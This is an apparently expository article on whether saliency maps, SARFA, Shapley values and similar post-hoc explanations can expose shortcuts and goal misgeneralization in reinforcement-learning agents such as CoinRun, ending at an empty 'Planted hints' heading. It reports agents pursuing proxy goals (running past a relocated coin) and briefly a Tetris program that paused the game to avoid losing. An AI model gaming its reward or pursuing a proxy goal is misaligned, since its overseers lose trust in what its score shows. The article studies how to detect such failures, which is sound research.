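# Whether Post-Hoc Explanations Reveal Spurious Features and Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning Agents

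## Shortcuts, wrong goals and explanations made after training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that its designers attach to the outcomes they want. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent can score very well in training and still rely on something that merely accompanied success, such as a score display, the scenery, or a prize that was always in the same place. When the surroundings change, it may fail. Researchers would like to find the problem before that happens, and one popular approach is to examine the trained network with tools that show which parts of an observation influence its output.

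The video game CoinRun, introduced by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates these terms. It is a side-scrolling platform game in which the character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles in between kill on contact. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. It has seven actions and earns a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else (*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). A level ends when the agent reaches the coin, dies, or has taken 1,000 steps. Levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a random program builds each one, so an agent can keep meeting new layouts indefinitely.

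A typical CoinRun agent is a neural network with two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each action based on the observation. The value function, or critic, uses the same observation to estimate future reward as a single number. Later rewards count for slightly less. With the usual discount of 0.999 per step, a coin the agent is certain to collect in 500 steps is worth about 6, and a coin within reach is worth about 10. The critic never chooses an action, but it guides training by providing the expected reward against which the result of an action is judged. An explanation can address either output, and the choice between them matters.

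Ordinary CoinRun levels always put the coin at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Cobbe and colleagues compared two network designs in full, and the better one solved about 98 percent of unseen levels after training on an unlimited supply. The same program built the test levels, with the coin in the same place, so this result is consistent with either strategy.

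### Four kinds of shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Similarly, a shortcut for an agent is a strategy that earns reward in training through a spurious feature or a wrong goal. A spurious feature is something in the observation that correlates with reward in training but may not elsewhere.

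Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, worked through a linear case in which the training score is exactly blind to the difference. Let $s$ be the true state of a control problem. The agent sees two encodings of it, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$. The matrix $W_c$ is the same in every level, while $W_\theta$ changes with the level $\theta$, and both preserve all the information in $s$ (that is, $W^\top W = I$). If the best action is $Ps$, then the policy

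$$a = \alpha\, P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s)$$

produces that action in its one training level for every value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ the policy uses only the encoding that carries over to new levels, and with $\alpha = 0$ only the one that does not. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the level-specific part, so a loss of performance on new levels is unavoidable.

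Shortcuts differ in what an explanation would have to show, and it is useful to sort them that way.

Some cues stay at a fixed spot on the screen, such as the timer in Sonic the Hedgehog. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another, a progress bar added to a version of Pong that plays out identically every time. An agent can pick the right moves from the bar alone, until the game starts from a different state. Such cues are easy to show in an explanation, which only has to mark the same small region in each frame, but a person still has to know what the region displays. Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares into the upper left corner of CoinRun to indicate the character's velocity. A good player needs that information, so a highlighted corner is not suspicious in itself.

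Scenery is a more diffuse cue. In a side-scrolling game, the background slides backward as the character advances, so Song and colleagues suggest that clouds and textures in Sonic can serve as a proxy for progress. An explanation would have to show influence spread over large areas that shift from frame to frame, which a viewer could easily mistake for noise.

A cue can also be an object that appears or moves with the relevant one. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a more controlled test, a grid world where the agent must pick up one of three balls and a red box stands next to the target ball, next to a wrong ball, or nowhere. If an explanation highlights the box and ball together, the agent could be tracking either. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to the game state or the image, would distinguish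 the two possibilities, for example by moving the box and leaving the ball in place.

A wrong goal is harder to spot in an explanation when it is a position or direction, such as "right", that no object or pixel represents. An agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin must still jump over pits and avoid enemies, so an explanation of its choices would mark the pits and enemies and look sensible. The sign of the wrong goal would be that the coin has no influence on the policy, and people are not good at noticing what a picture leaves out.

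These categories do not cover every case. An agent may respond to the right object for the wrong reason, such as its colour instead of its shape, and the explanation then highlights the correct region.

### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term goal misgeneralization only for agents that keep their skills when the environment changes. An agent trained on a reward $R$ (the intended goal) remains as competent as before but collects little of $R$, because its behaviour now appears to optimize some other reward $R'$ (the proxy goal). The standard example is their CoinRun agent, which still dodges and jumps well but mostly runs past a relocated coin to the end of the level. The term excludes agents that learned a shortcut and then get stuck or die at the first obstacle in a changed environment.

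Langosco and colleagues take their criterion for "appears to optimize" from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method is to describe the same system as a "device", meaning a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and as an "agent" that pursues a goal, then see which description fits its behaviour better. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since a wish to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of weights, and a thermostat is a borderline case.

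Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of one run. The two descriptions assign it the probabilities

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

The left-hand sum runs over candidate goals. Each term is the probability of the trajectory if something were pursuing goal $R$, weighted by the prior plausibility $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$. The right-hand sum does the same for fixed response rules $d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. If both descriptions start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the behaviour is goal-directed as $p_{\rm agt}/(p_{\rm agt}+p_{\rm dev})$. The same rule ranks the candidate goals, which also gives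 a guess at the proxy.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid world. Every accessible square was a candidate goal, with equal weight. A device's only input was the type of cell ahead of it in the direction of its last move. They scripted four types of run. The in-distribution run takes the shortest path to a goal in its usual place. The wrong-goal run takes the shortest path to that usual place even though the goal has moved. The lost-skills run imitates a policy that memorized one route. From an unfamiliar start, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches the old route, which it then follows. The robust run takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

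| Run | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost skills | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit. The wrong-goal run is classified as goal-directed just as clearly as the robust one, but the lost-skills run is not. Fifty random choices among four directions would score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$ on this scale, so neither description of the lost-skills run did better than guessing, though the device description fit slightly better than the other.

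This checks the definition more than any trained network, since the right answers were built into the scripts. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to write down and that the calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they instead watch what the agent does and propose a plausible proxy goal.

The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "low reward". In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a possible one from another context. They call performance detrimental if it falls below the value obtained when no agent is deployed. A CoinRun agent that misses every coin earns zero, which is no worse than deploying no agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that does worse. It learned to visit coloured spheres in the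 right order alongside an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill rather than of goal. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new environment, which Langosco and colleagues do not. Both definitions concern behaviour and do not require the network to contain an inner representation of a goal.

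Not every shortcut amounts to goal misgeneralization. A Pong agent that relies on the progress bar would probably just miss the ball if the game started differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as one of emphasis, with goal misgeneralization emphasizing shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

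A badly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. This behavior satisfied the scoring, which was badly designed. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct. CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, so an agent that runs past the coin scores poorly. The designers' reward would therefore reveal the failure, provided that somebody tests the agent on levels where pursuing its learned goal does not also lead it to the coin.

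Abdel Sadek and colleagues make precise which levels those are. A level $\theta$ fails to distinguish the proxy goal $\tilde R$ from the intended goal $R$ if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards. A separating test uses levels where this breaks down, for instance with the coin halfway along and the wall still at the end. Such levels have to be reasonably common in training to do any good there. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if separating levels make up a share of at most $\varepsilon$ of training, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best training score while pursuing the proxy everywhere. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists, not that training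 will find it.

### What it would mean to reveal a shortcut

An agent that relies on a shortcut or pursues the wrong goal may show no sign of it until a test where the intended behaviour would differ. In an experiment from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers could not tell agents trained with planted hints from control agents by watching them play. This is why explanations are of interest. The literature distinguishes agents that are interpretable by design, such as small decision trees, from post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an opaque network after training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds no consensus on how to classify the field, but it makes this same distinction, as does *TREX* (2026). *TREX* also separates local explanations of single decisions from global explanations of overall behaviour.

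The two post-hoc methods that matter most here are saliency maps and feature visualization. A saliency map is a heat map over the observation that shows how strongly each region affects an agent's output. It is one form of attribution, which divides an output among inputs or internal activations. Feature visualization shows what a neuron or combination of neurons responds to, using either an artificially optimized image or examples from real play.

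Claims that such methods "reveal" a shortcut can mean three things of increasing usefulness.

In the weakest sense, an explanation reveals a shortcut if it contains evidence of it. The explanation must look different for an agent that relies on a timer, for example, than for one that does not, so highlighting the timer is not enough. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto X-ray images and found that attribution maps gave weight to the tag even for image classifiers that did not rely on it. But Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained a program to distinguish the heat maps of image classifiers that took shortcuts from those of classifiers that did not. On new networks, it was right 72 to 83 percent of the time, depending on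 the planted cue, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The heat maps therefore did contain evidence, though often in a form that people could not see.

Under a stricter standard, a person must notice the shortcut without already suspecting it. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network and has never heard of the tag. This is the realistic situation, and finding the shortcut is much harder in it, because someone who already suspects the timer can choose the frames and know where to look.

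The most demanding standard requires an explanation to predict the agent's behaviour in a separating test. Someone given only the explanation and the ordinary levels should be able to say whether the agent will turn aside for a coin placed halfway along. A heat map of the value function might highlight the coin without showing whether the agent will turn aside for it, because the value function does not choose the agent's actions. A heat map of the policy describes the output that does choose them, but only for the observations used to make the map, in which the coin was always at the far right. The prediction must also be made before the test, because almost any heat map can be made to fit once the agent has run past the coin.

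## How a saliency map of an agent is computed

Saliency methods differ in how they change the observation and which output they measure, and either choice can hide a shortcut. It helps to try all the methods on a case small enough that the right answer is known.

Let $c$ be 1 when the coin is in view and 0 when it is not, and let $w$ do the same for the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. Suppose the critic computes

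$$V = a\,c + (1-a)\,w .$$

The coin and the wall always appear together in training, so $c=w$ and the formula gives $V=c$ for any $a$. Training therefore cannot favour one value of $a$ over another, just as it could not fix $\alpha$ in the linear policy of Song and colleagues. The critic relies on the coin alone when $a=1$ and on the wall alone when $a=0$, but $a$ can also lie outside this range. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, the network might add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Dividing the coin's contribution by 2 gives $a=\tfrac12$ in the first case and $a=\tfrac32$ in the second. An explanation has to recover $a$ to reveal which cue the critic relies on.

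### The gradient map

The simplest method computes the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels $x_i$ of an observation. A gradient map of the critic shows the size of $\partial V/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the value estimate $V$ changes as pixel $i$ changes slightly. A gradient map of the actor uses the derivatives of its logits, which are raw scores, one per action. A softmax function turns the logits into action probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. The full table of the logits' derivatives is the Jacobian matrix, so researchers also call these maps Jacobian maps. The method takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network, the procedure already used in training, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every pixel.

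In the example, $\partial V/\partial c = a$ and $\partial V/\partial w = 1-a$, so the gradient recovers $a$ exactly, including its sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of linear function to illustrate an explanation that tracks the model, because the gradient of a linear function is its weights.

A real network receives pixels and has to build its own coin and wall detectors. If $c$ and $w$ now stand for the outputs of those detectors, the chain rule gives

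$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} = a\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} + (1-a)\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_i}.$$

If a coin detector has already reached its maximum, a small change in one coin pixel does not affect its output, so the coin can stay dark on the map even when $a=1$. This is usually called saturation. One remedy is integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. The detectors may also use different numbers of pixels, so the brightness of a region is only a rough guide to $a$.

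### Blurring part of the frame

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reports that Jacobian maps of game-playing agents were generally poor, and suggests a reason. The gradient points toward whatever tiny change moves the output fastest, and that change need not look like anything that could happen in the game. The alternative it introduced removes information from one spot at a time. For a frame $I$ and a location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

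$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I\odot(1-M(i,j)) + A(I)\odot M(i,j).$$

Here $A(I)$ is a copy of the whole frame under a Gaussian blur of width 3 pixels, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M(i,j)$ is a round mask, strongest at $(i,j)$, that fades over about 5 pixels. Near the chosen spot the altered frame is the blurred copy, and farther away it is the original. The network then processes both versions. With $I'$ for the altered frame and $\pi_u$ for the list of logits, the scores for the actor and the critic are

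$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\,\big(V(I)-V(I')\big)^2 .$$

Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 altered frames, and enlarging the resulting grid gives the map. The published pictures show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. These agents had a memory. Because the method blurs only the current frame, an object may look unimportant if the agent can work out its position from earlier frames.

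If a blur removes only the coin, the value estimate in the example falls by $a$ and the coin scores $\tfrac12 a^2$. The wall, blurred out in the same way, scores $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$. Squaring discards the sign of each change. At $a=\tfrac34$ the wall adds to the value and at $a=\tfrac32$ it subtracts from it, but in both cases the coin scores nine times as much as the wall, so the two maps are identical once the brightest point of each is scaled to full brightness.

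### Masking objects, and SARFA

Many Atari agents have no separate actor and critic. A deep Q-network estimates $Q(s,u)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $u$ in state $s$, and picks the action $\hat u$ with the highest estimate. For such agents Iyer and colleagues proposed object masking in 2018. A template-matching program finds the objects in a frame, paints over one of them to give an altered state $s'$, and scores it by

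$$S = Q(s,\hat u) - Q(s',\hat u).$$

Applying the same subtraction to the value estimate in the example gives $a$ for the coin and $1-a$ for the wall, and it keeps the sign. But a Q-value depends on both how good the situation is and how good the action is. If a coin raises every Q-value by 1, it scores 1 even though it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, so the map is closer to describing how the agent evaluates the situation than how it chooses an action.

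Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, show the problem in a chess position where the program Stockfish traps a rook and a queen with a bishop move. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so both object masking and the blur formulas mark it as important. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values to shares with a softmax and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

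$$P(s,\hat u)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat u)}}{\sum_u e^{Q(s,u)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat u)-P(s',\hat u).$$

It then applies a softmax to the remaining actions only and computes $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between their shares after and before the change. A large divergence means that the object mostly affects actions other than the chosen one. The final score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either ingredient is low:

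$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

Suppose an agent in front of a pit has Q-values of 2 for jumping, 0 for walking right and 0 for walking left, so that jumping has a share of 0.79. Removing a coin lowers all three values by 1. Object masking gives the coin a score of 1, but the shares do not move, so SARFA gives it 0. Removing the pit instead raises walking right to 2 and leaves the other values alone. Object masking gives the pit 0, because jumping is worth as much as before, although the pit is the only reason to jump. Under SARFA the share of jumping drops to 0.47, so $\Delta p=0.32$, $K=0.75$ and the pit scores 0.45. (Without the penalty for affecting other actions it would score 0.48. Obstacles matter precisely because they make an alternative worse, so the penalty always costs them something.)

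SARFA therefore explains the choice of action, which is the actor's job, even though it uses value estimates. When the coin and the wall each raise the Q-values of all actions equally, SARFA gives both a saliency of zero for every $a$. This is correct, because neither affects the choice of action, but it doesn't help determine $a$.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players who solved puzzles. The players got 72 percent right with SARFA maps, 57 percent with no map and 41 percent with blur-style maps. This shows that SARFA highlighted pieces useful to a human solver, but not that those pieces influenced the program's choice of move.

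### Shapley values

If either of two cues is enough for a network's decision, removing one cue at a time changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Shapley values, which economists developed to divide a joint payoff among partners, avoid this by considering every combination of cues. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of three parties holding 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties make a majority and no party has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

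For a network, the features of the observation take the place of the parties. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(C)$ the output when only the features in $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big],$$

the average change in output when feature $i$ becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known. With two cues this reduces to

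$$\phi_{\text{coin}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{coin})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{wall})\big].$$

A network can't produce an output from only part of an observation, so defining $v(C)$, the output when only the features in $C$ are known, requires choosing how to handle the missing features. The observational definition averages the output over frames in the data that share the known features. The interventional definition keeps the known features and fills in the rest from other frames, even if the resulting combination never occurs.

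Suppose the end of the level is in view in a fifth of training frames, so $v(\varnothing)=0.2$ under both definitions. Under the observational definition, a visible coin implies a visible wall and vice versa, so $v(\text{coin})=v(\text{wall})=v(\text{both})=1$ and each cue gets $\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0)=0.4$, whatever the value of $a$. Under the interventional definition, the wall accompanies a known coin only a fifth of the time, so $v(\text{coin})=a+0.2(1-a)$, which gives $0.8a$ for the coin and $0.8(1-a)$ for the wall. This matches the general result for linear models in Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where each feature gets its weight times its difference from the average.

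The table gives the scores for a frame with both cues in view, coin first and wall second.

| $a$ | Gradient or object masking | Blur | Interventional Shapley | Observational Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| ½ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| ¾ | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.281, 0.031 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
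| 1½ | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.125, 0.125 | 1.2, −0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the observational definition, and one of their examples has the same outcome. A self-driving car meets two road signs, one with a right arrow and "10 miles", the other with a left arrow and "2 miles". Either the arrow or the number is enough to predict which way the car will turn, so each gets 0.25 for the turn it takes. If the car followed the arrow, ignored the number, and turned at random whenever the arrow was missing, a calculation using that rule would give the arrow 0.5 and the number 0.

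They accept this for two reasons. Neural networks tend to use every feature a little, so a guarantee that unused features score zero seldom matters in practice. Filling in features independently can also produce combinations that match no valid state, where the network's output has no clear meaning.

The SVERL framework uses Shapley values to explain an agent's behaviour, predictions or outcomes, depending on how $v(C)$ is defined for a set of known features $C$. For behaviour, $v(C)$ is the expected probability of an action, so the Shapley values describe the actor. For predictions, it is the expected value estimate, so they describe the critic. For outcomes, it is the reward the agent would go on to earn if it had to choose its action in this one state from the known features alone. The three explanations can disagree. For example, at the car's first junction both roads to the destination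 are equally long, so the arrow affects which way the car turns but not the outcome.

The observational values depend on which states the agent visits. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier version of SVERL, derives the conditional frequencies by letting the agent act in its environment and counting how often it reaches each state. If the counts come from ordinary CoinRun levels, the positions of the coin and the wall remain correlated. Levels with a relocated coin would break that correlation, but anyone who thinks of making them can learn what the agent pursues by watching where it goes, without a saliency map.

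Researchers disagree about which definition to prefer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one camp that recommends the interventional version for almost all purposes and another that objects because it can give correlated features implausibly large scores. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In their model of loan defaults, changing the features ranked highest by interventional values lowered an applicant's predicted risk much faster than changing those ranked highest by observational values. In their simulated data on genes and drug response, observational values found more of the genes that affected the response. Searching for a shortcut resembles the loan case, because the aim is to find what a particular network relies on, and observational values spread credit to features the network may not use.

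Computing exact Shapley values is also impractical for images, because the number of combinations doubles with each feature and a 64-by-64 image has 4,096 pixel positions. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to predict the agent's output when some features are hidden, and another to predict the Shapley values directly, so a single model works for all states. They prove that with enough capacity and perfect training, the method recovers the exact values, which in the coin-and-wall example are the observational values, 0.4 and 0.4.

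### A policy that always moves right

An actor that moves right with probability 1 whatever the observation has a blank saliency map. The derivatives of that probability with respect to the pixels are zero, every Shapley value is zero, and blurring, masking or replacing any part of the frame leaves the probability unchanged. The blank map is correct, since no part of the image influences the action, but it looks the same as a failed computation. It also does not show the goal of moving right, because that goal is in the fixed part of the network's output rather than in its response to pixels.

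Shapley values divide the difference between the output for a given frame and the average output, $v(\varnothing)$, among the features, and leave the average unexplained. If an agent moves right in 95 percent of the frames it visits, then in a frame where it is certain to move right, only 0.05 of the probability is left to divide.

The blur formula can highlight a feature that has no effect on what the agent does. It compares logits, which gave sharper pictures than probabilities did, but adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the coin raises each of seven logits by 1. Blurring the coin away then gives a score of $\tfrac12\times 7=3.5$, so the actor's map highlights the coin.

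A trained agent that runs right also reacts to obstacles, so its saliency map is not empty. Suppose an obstacle scores 0.5 in one frame and the coin scores 0.001. If software rescales each map so that its highest score is fully bright, only the obstacle is visible. If the next frame has no obstacle, the coin's 0.001 becomes the highest score and the coin appears fully bright, even though its score has not changed. Using one fixed scale for all frames would prevent this.

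Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, also criticize methods that look for whatever preserves the agent's action. They argue that if two agents move right in the same frame, one to catch a ball in the middle and the other to dodge a ball on the left, such methods would give both the same map despite their opposite goals. This is slightly overstated, since the agents are different networks and may respond differently once part of the frame is hidden. Yang and colleagues instead look for features that preserve the reward. In ordinary CoinRun levels this adds little, because running right earns the same reward as seeking the coin.

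Some newer methods train a second network to draw the map, and these can highlight regions that don't affect the agent's choice. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionMask, which learns a mask for each action. Training rewards a mask if the agent still picks the action when it gets only the highlighted region, and if its choice becomes close to random when it gets only the rest of the frame. A further term pushes the mask's average brightness toward a preset level. If a policy always moves right, the masks don't change its choice, so only the brightness term has any effect, and VisionMask would highlight an arbitrary part of the frame.

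### Frames the network never met

Blurring and masking both rely on the network's output for an altered frame, and training may have placed no constraint on that output. The example needs one more term to show this:

$$V = a\,c+(1-a)\,w+k\,(c-w)^2 .$$

The new term is zero whenever the coin and the wall appear together, so every $k$ fits the training data equally well, as does every $a$. When $a=\tfrac12$, the value with $k=\tfrac12$ is 1 if either cue is in view, and the value with $k=-\tfrac12$ is 1 only if both are. The gradient at a normal frame is $\tfrac12$ for each cue in both cases, while masking gives 0 for each cue in the first case and 1 for each in the second. The gradient therefore recovers $a$ but does not determine the value the critic would give a coin without a wall, which is $a+k$. The masking result depends on $k$ because masking produces a frame with one cue missing.

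A frame altered to hide a coin usually does not look like a real level without one. A grey square removes an object but adds its own edges and colour, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* notes that such a square might make an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. Blurring is meant to add less, by making an object's position uncertain instead of deleting the object, but the game never draws a blurred ball either. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe the problem in causal terms. A game draws each picture from a hidden state, such as the positions of all objects. Saliency methods change the picture but not the state, so they produce images the game could not have drawn, for which the network's function may not be well defined.

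Interventional Shapley values have the same weakness. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the filled-in data points for two correlated features, and some fall well outside the training data. This is harmless for a linear model, which follows the same straight line everywhere, but a neural network may behave differently there. One proposed compromise is to fill in only combinations that resemble real data, but in the coin-and-wall example the only such combinations are "both" and "neither", which cannot reveal $a$.

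### Testing whether a map reflects the trained network

Nobody knows the correct map for a real agent, so researchers test for properties that a correct map must have. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change. In tests on image classifiers, plain gradient maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it moves back through the network, stayed almost the same even after all the learned weights were replaced. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any information about a network.

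Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, so someone judging the map by eye could miss the change. The signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a heat map of absolute values does not show signs. A second check used networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, and some of the maps again looked plausible.

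*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the check depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. A method can also pass without revealing which cue a critic relies on. In the example, replacing the weights $a$ and $1-a$ with random weights $b$ and $d$ changes the observational Shapley values from 0.4 to $0.4(b+d)$ for each cue. The values therefore pass the check, but they still cannot distinguish a critic that relies on the coin from one that relies on the wall.

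Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied these checks to agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods on 1,000 frames from each game. The blur method's maps depended only weakly on the output layer, which most directly sets the decision. Covering spots with black instead of blurring them made little difference. Counting only the change in the chosen action's score, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, greatly increased the dependence, which fits the example of the seven logits.

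Huber and colleagues' other test starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers about 1 percent of it at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output should recover quickly. They measured recovery separately for the value of the situation and for the advantage of the chosen action over others. The simplest method, which covers one square at a time, did best for value, and SARFA did best for advantage. In Frostbite, with black as the cover, the square method scored 5.65 for value, compared with 0.51 for a random map, and SARFA scored 1.22 for advantage, compared with 0.16.

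None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the on-screen score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, so it can affect a value estimate without affecting the next move. A saliency map of a Q-network that highlights the score is therefore weak evidence that the agent acts on the score.

The ranking of methods changed when the covering was random noise instead of black, and random maps then beat every method on advantage in both Frostbite and Space Invaders. Remaking the SARFA maps with noise raised their Frostbite score to 0.73, against 0.40 for a random map, but lowered their results on the black test to about chance. Huber and colleagues conclude that such maps measure sensitivity to one particular kind of alteration. One would expect this if the network's output on altered frames is largely arbitrary.

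Zuo and colleagues used a similar standard in six environments. In Super Mario Bros., the agent chose its original action 96 percent of the time when VisionMask's maps were applied to the frame, compared with 17 percent for both the blur method and SARFA. In a highway-driving simulator, the scores were much closer, at 98 percent for VisionMask and SARFA and 93 percent for the blur method. VisionMask's lead is not surprising, because it was trained on nearly the same quantity that this test measures. If a policy always moved right, all maps would score 100 percent, whatever they highlighted.

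Other recent work tries to use attribution more systematically or to find a firmer standard for judging it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how an agent's focus shifts during training. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output back through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) argues that nobody can confirm a heat map when the network's true reasons are unknown. It provides a differentiable version of the Atari console, so that researchers can compare attributions with a complex mechanism they know completely. This comparison can expose a bad attribution method, but it doesn't explain how the trained agent works.

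*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour. Its benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, with three agents trained on different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of an agent and must predict the agent's decision in a state the explanation did not cover. The benchmark treats SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, as useful but possibly noisy evidence, and treats tools that edit the state and check what the agent then does as more reliable. Good predictions in new states would still be little evidence about a proxy goal unless the proxy and intended goals led to different actions in some of those states.

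## Score displays, timers and planted hints that saliency maps exposed

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from cases where researchers could check a map another way. For example, they can plant a shortcut themselves, so they know what a map should show before they draw it.

### Planted hints

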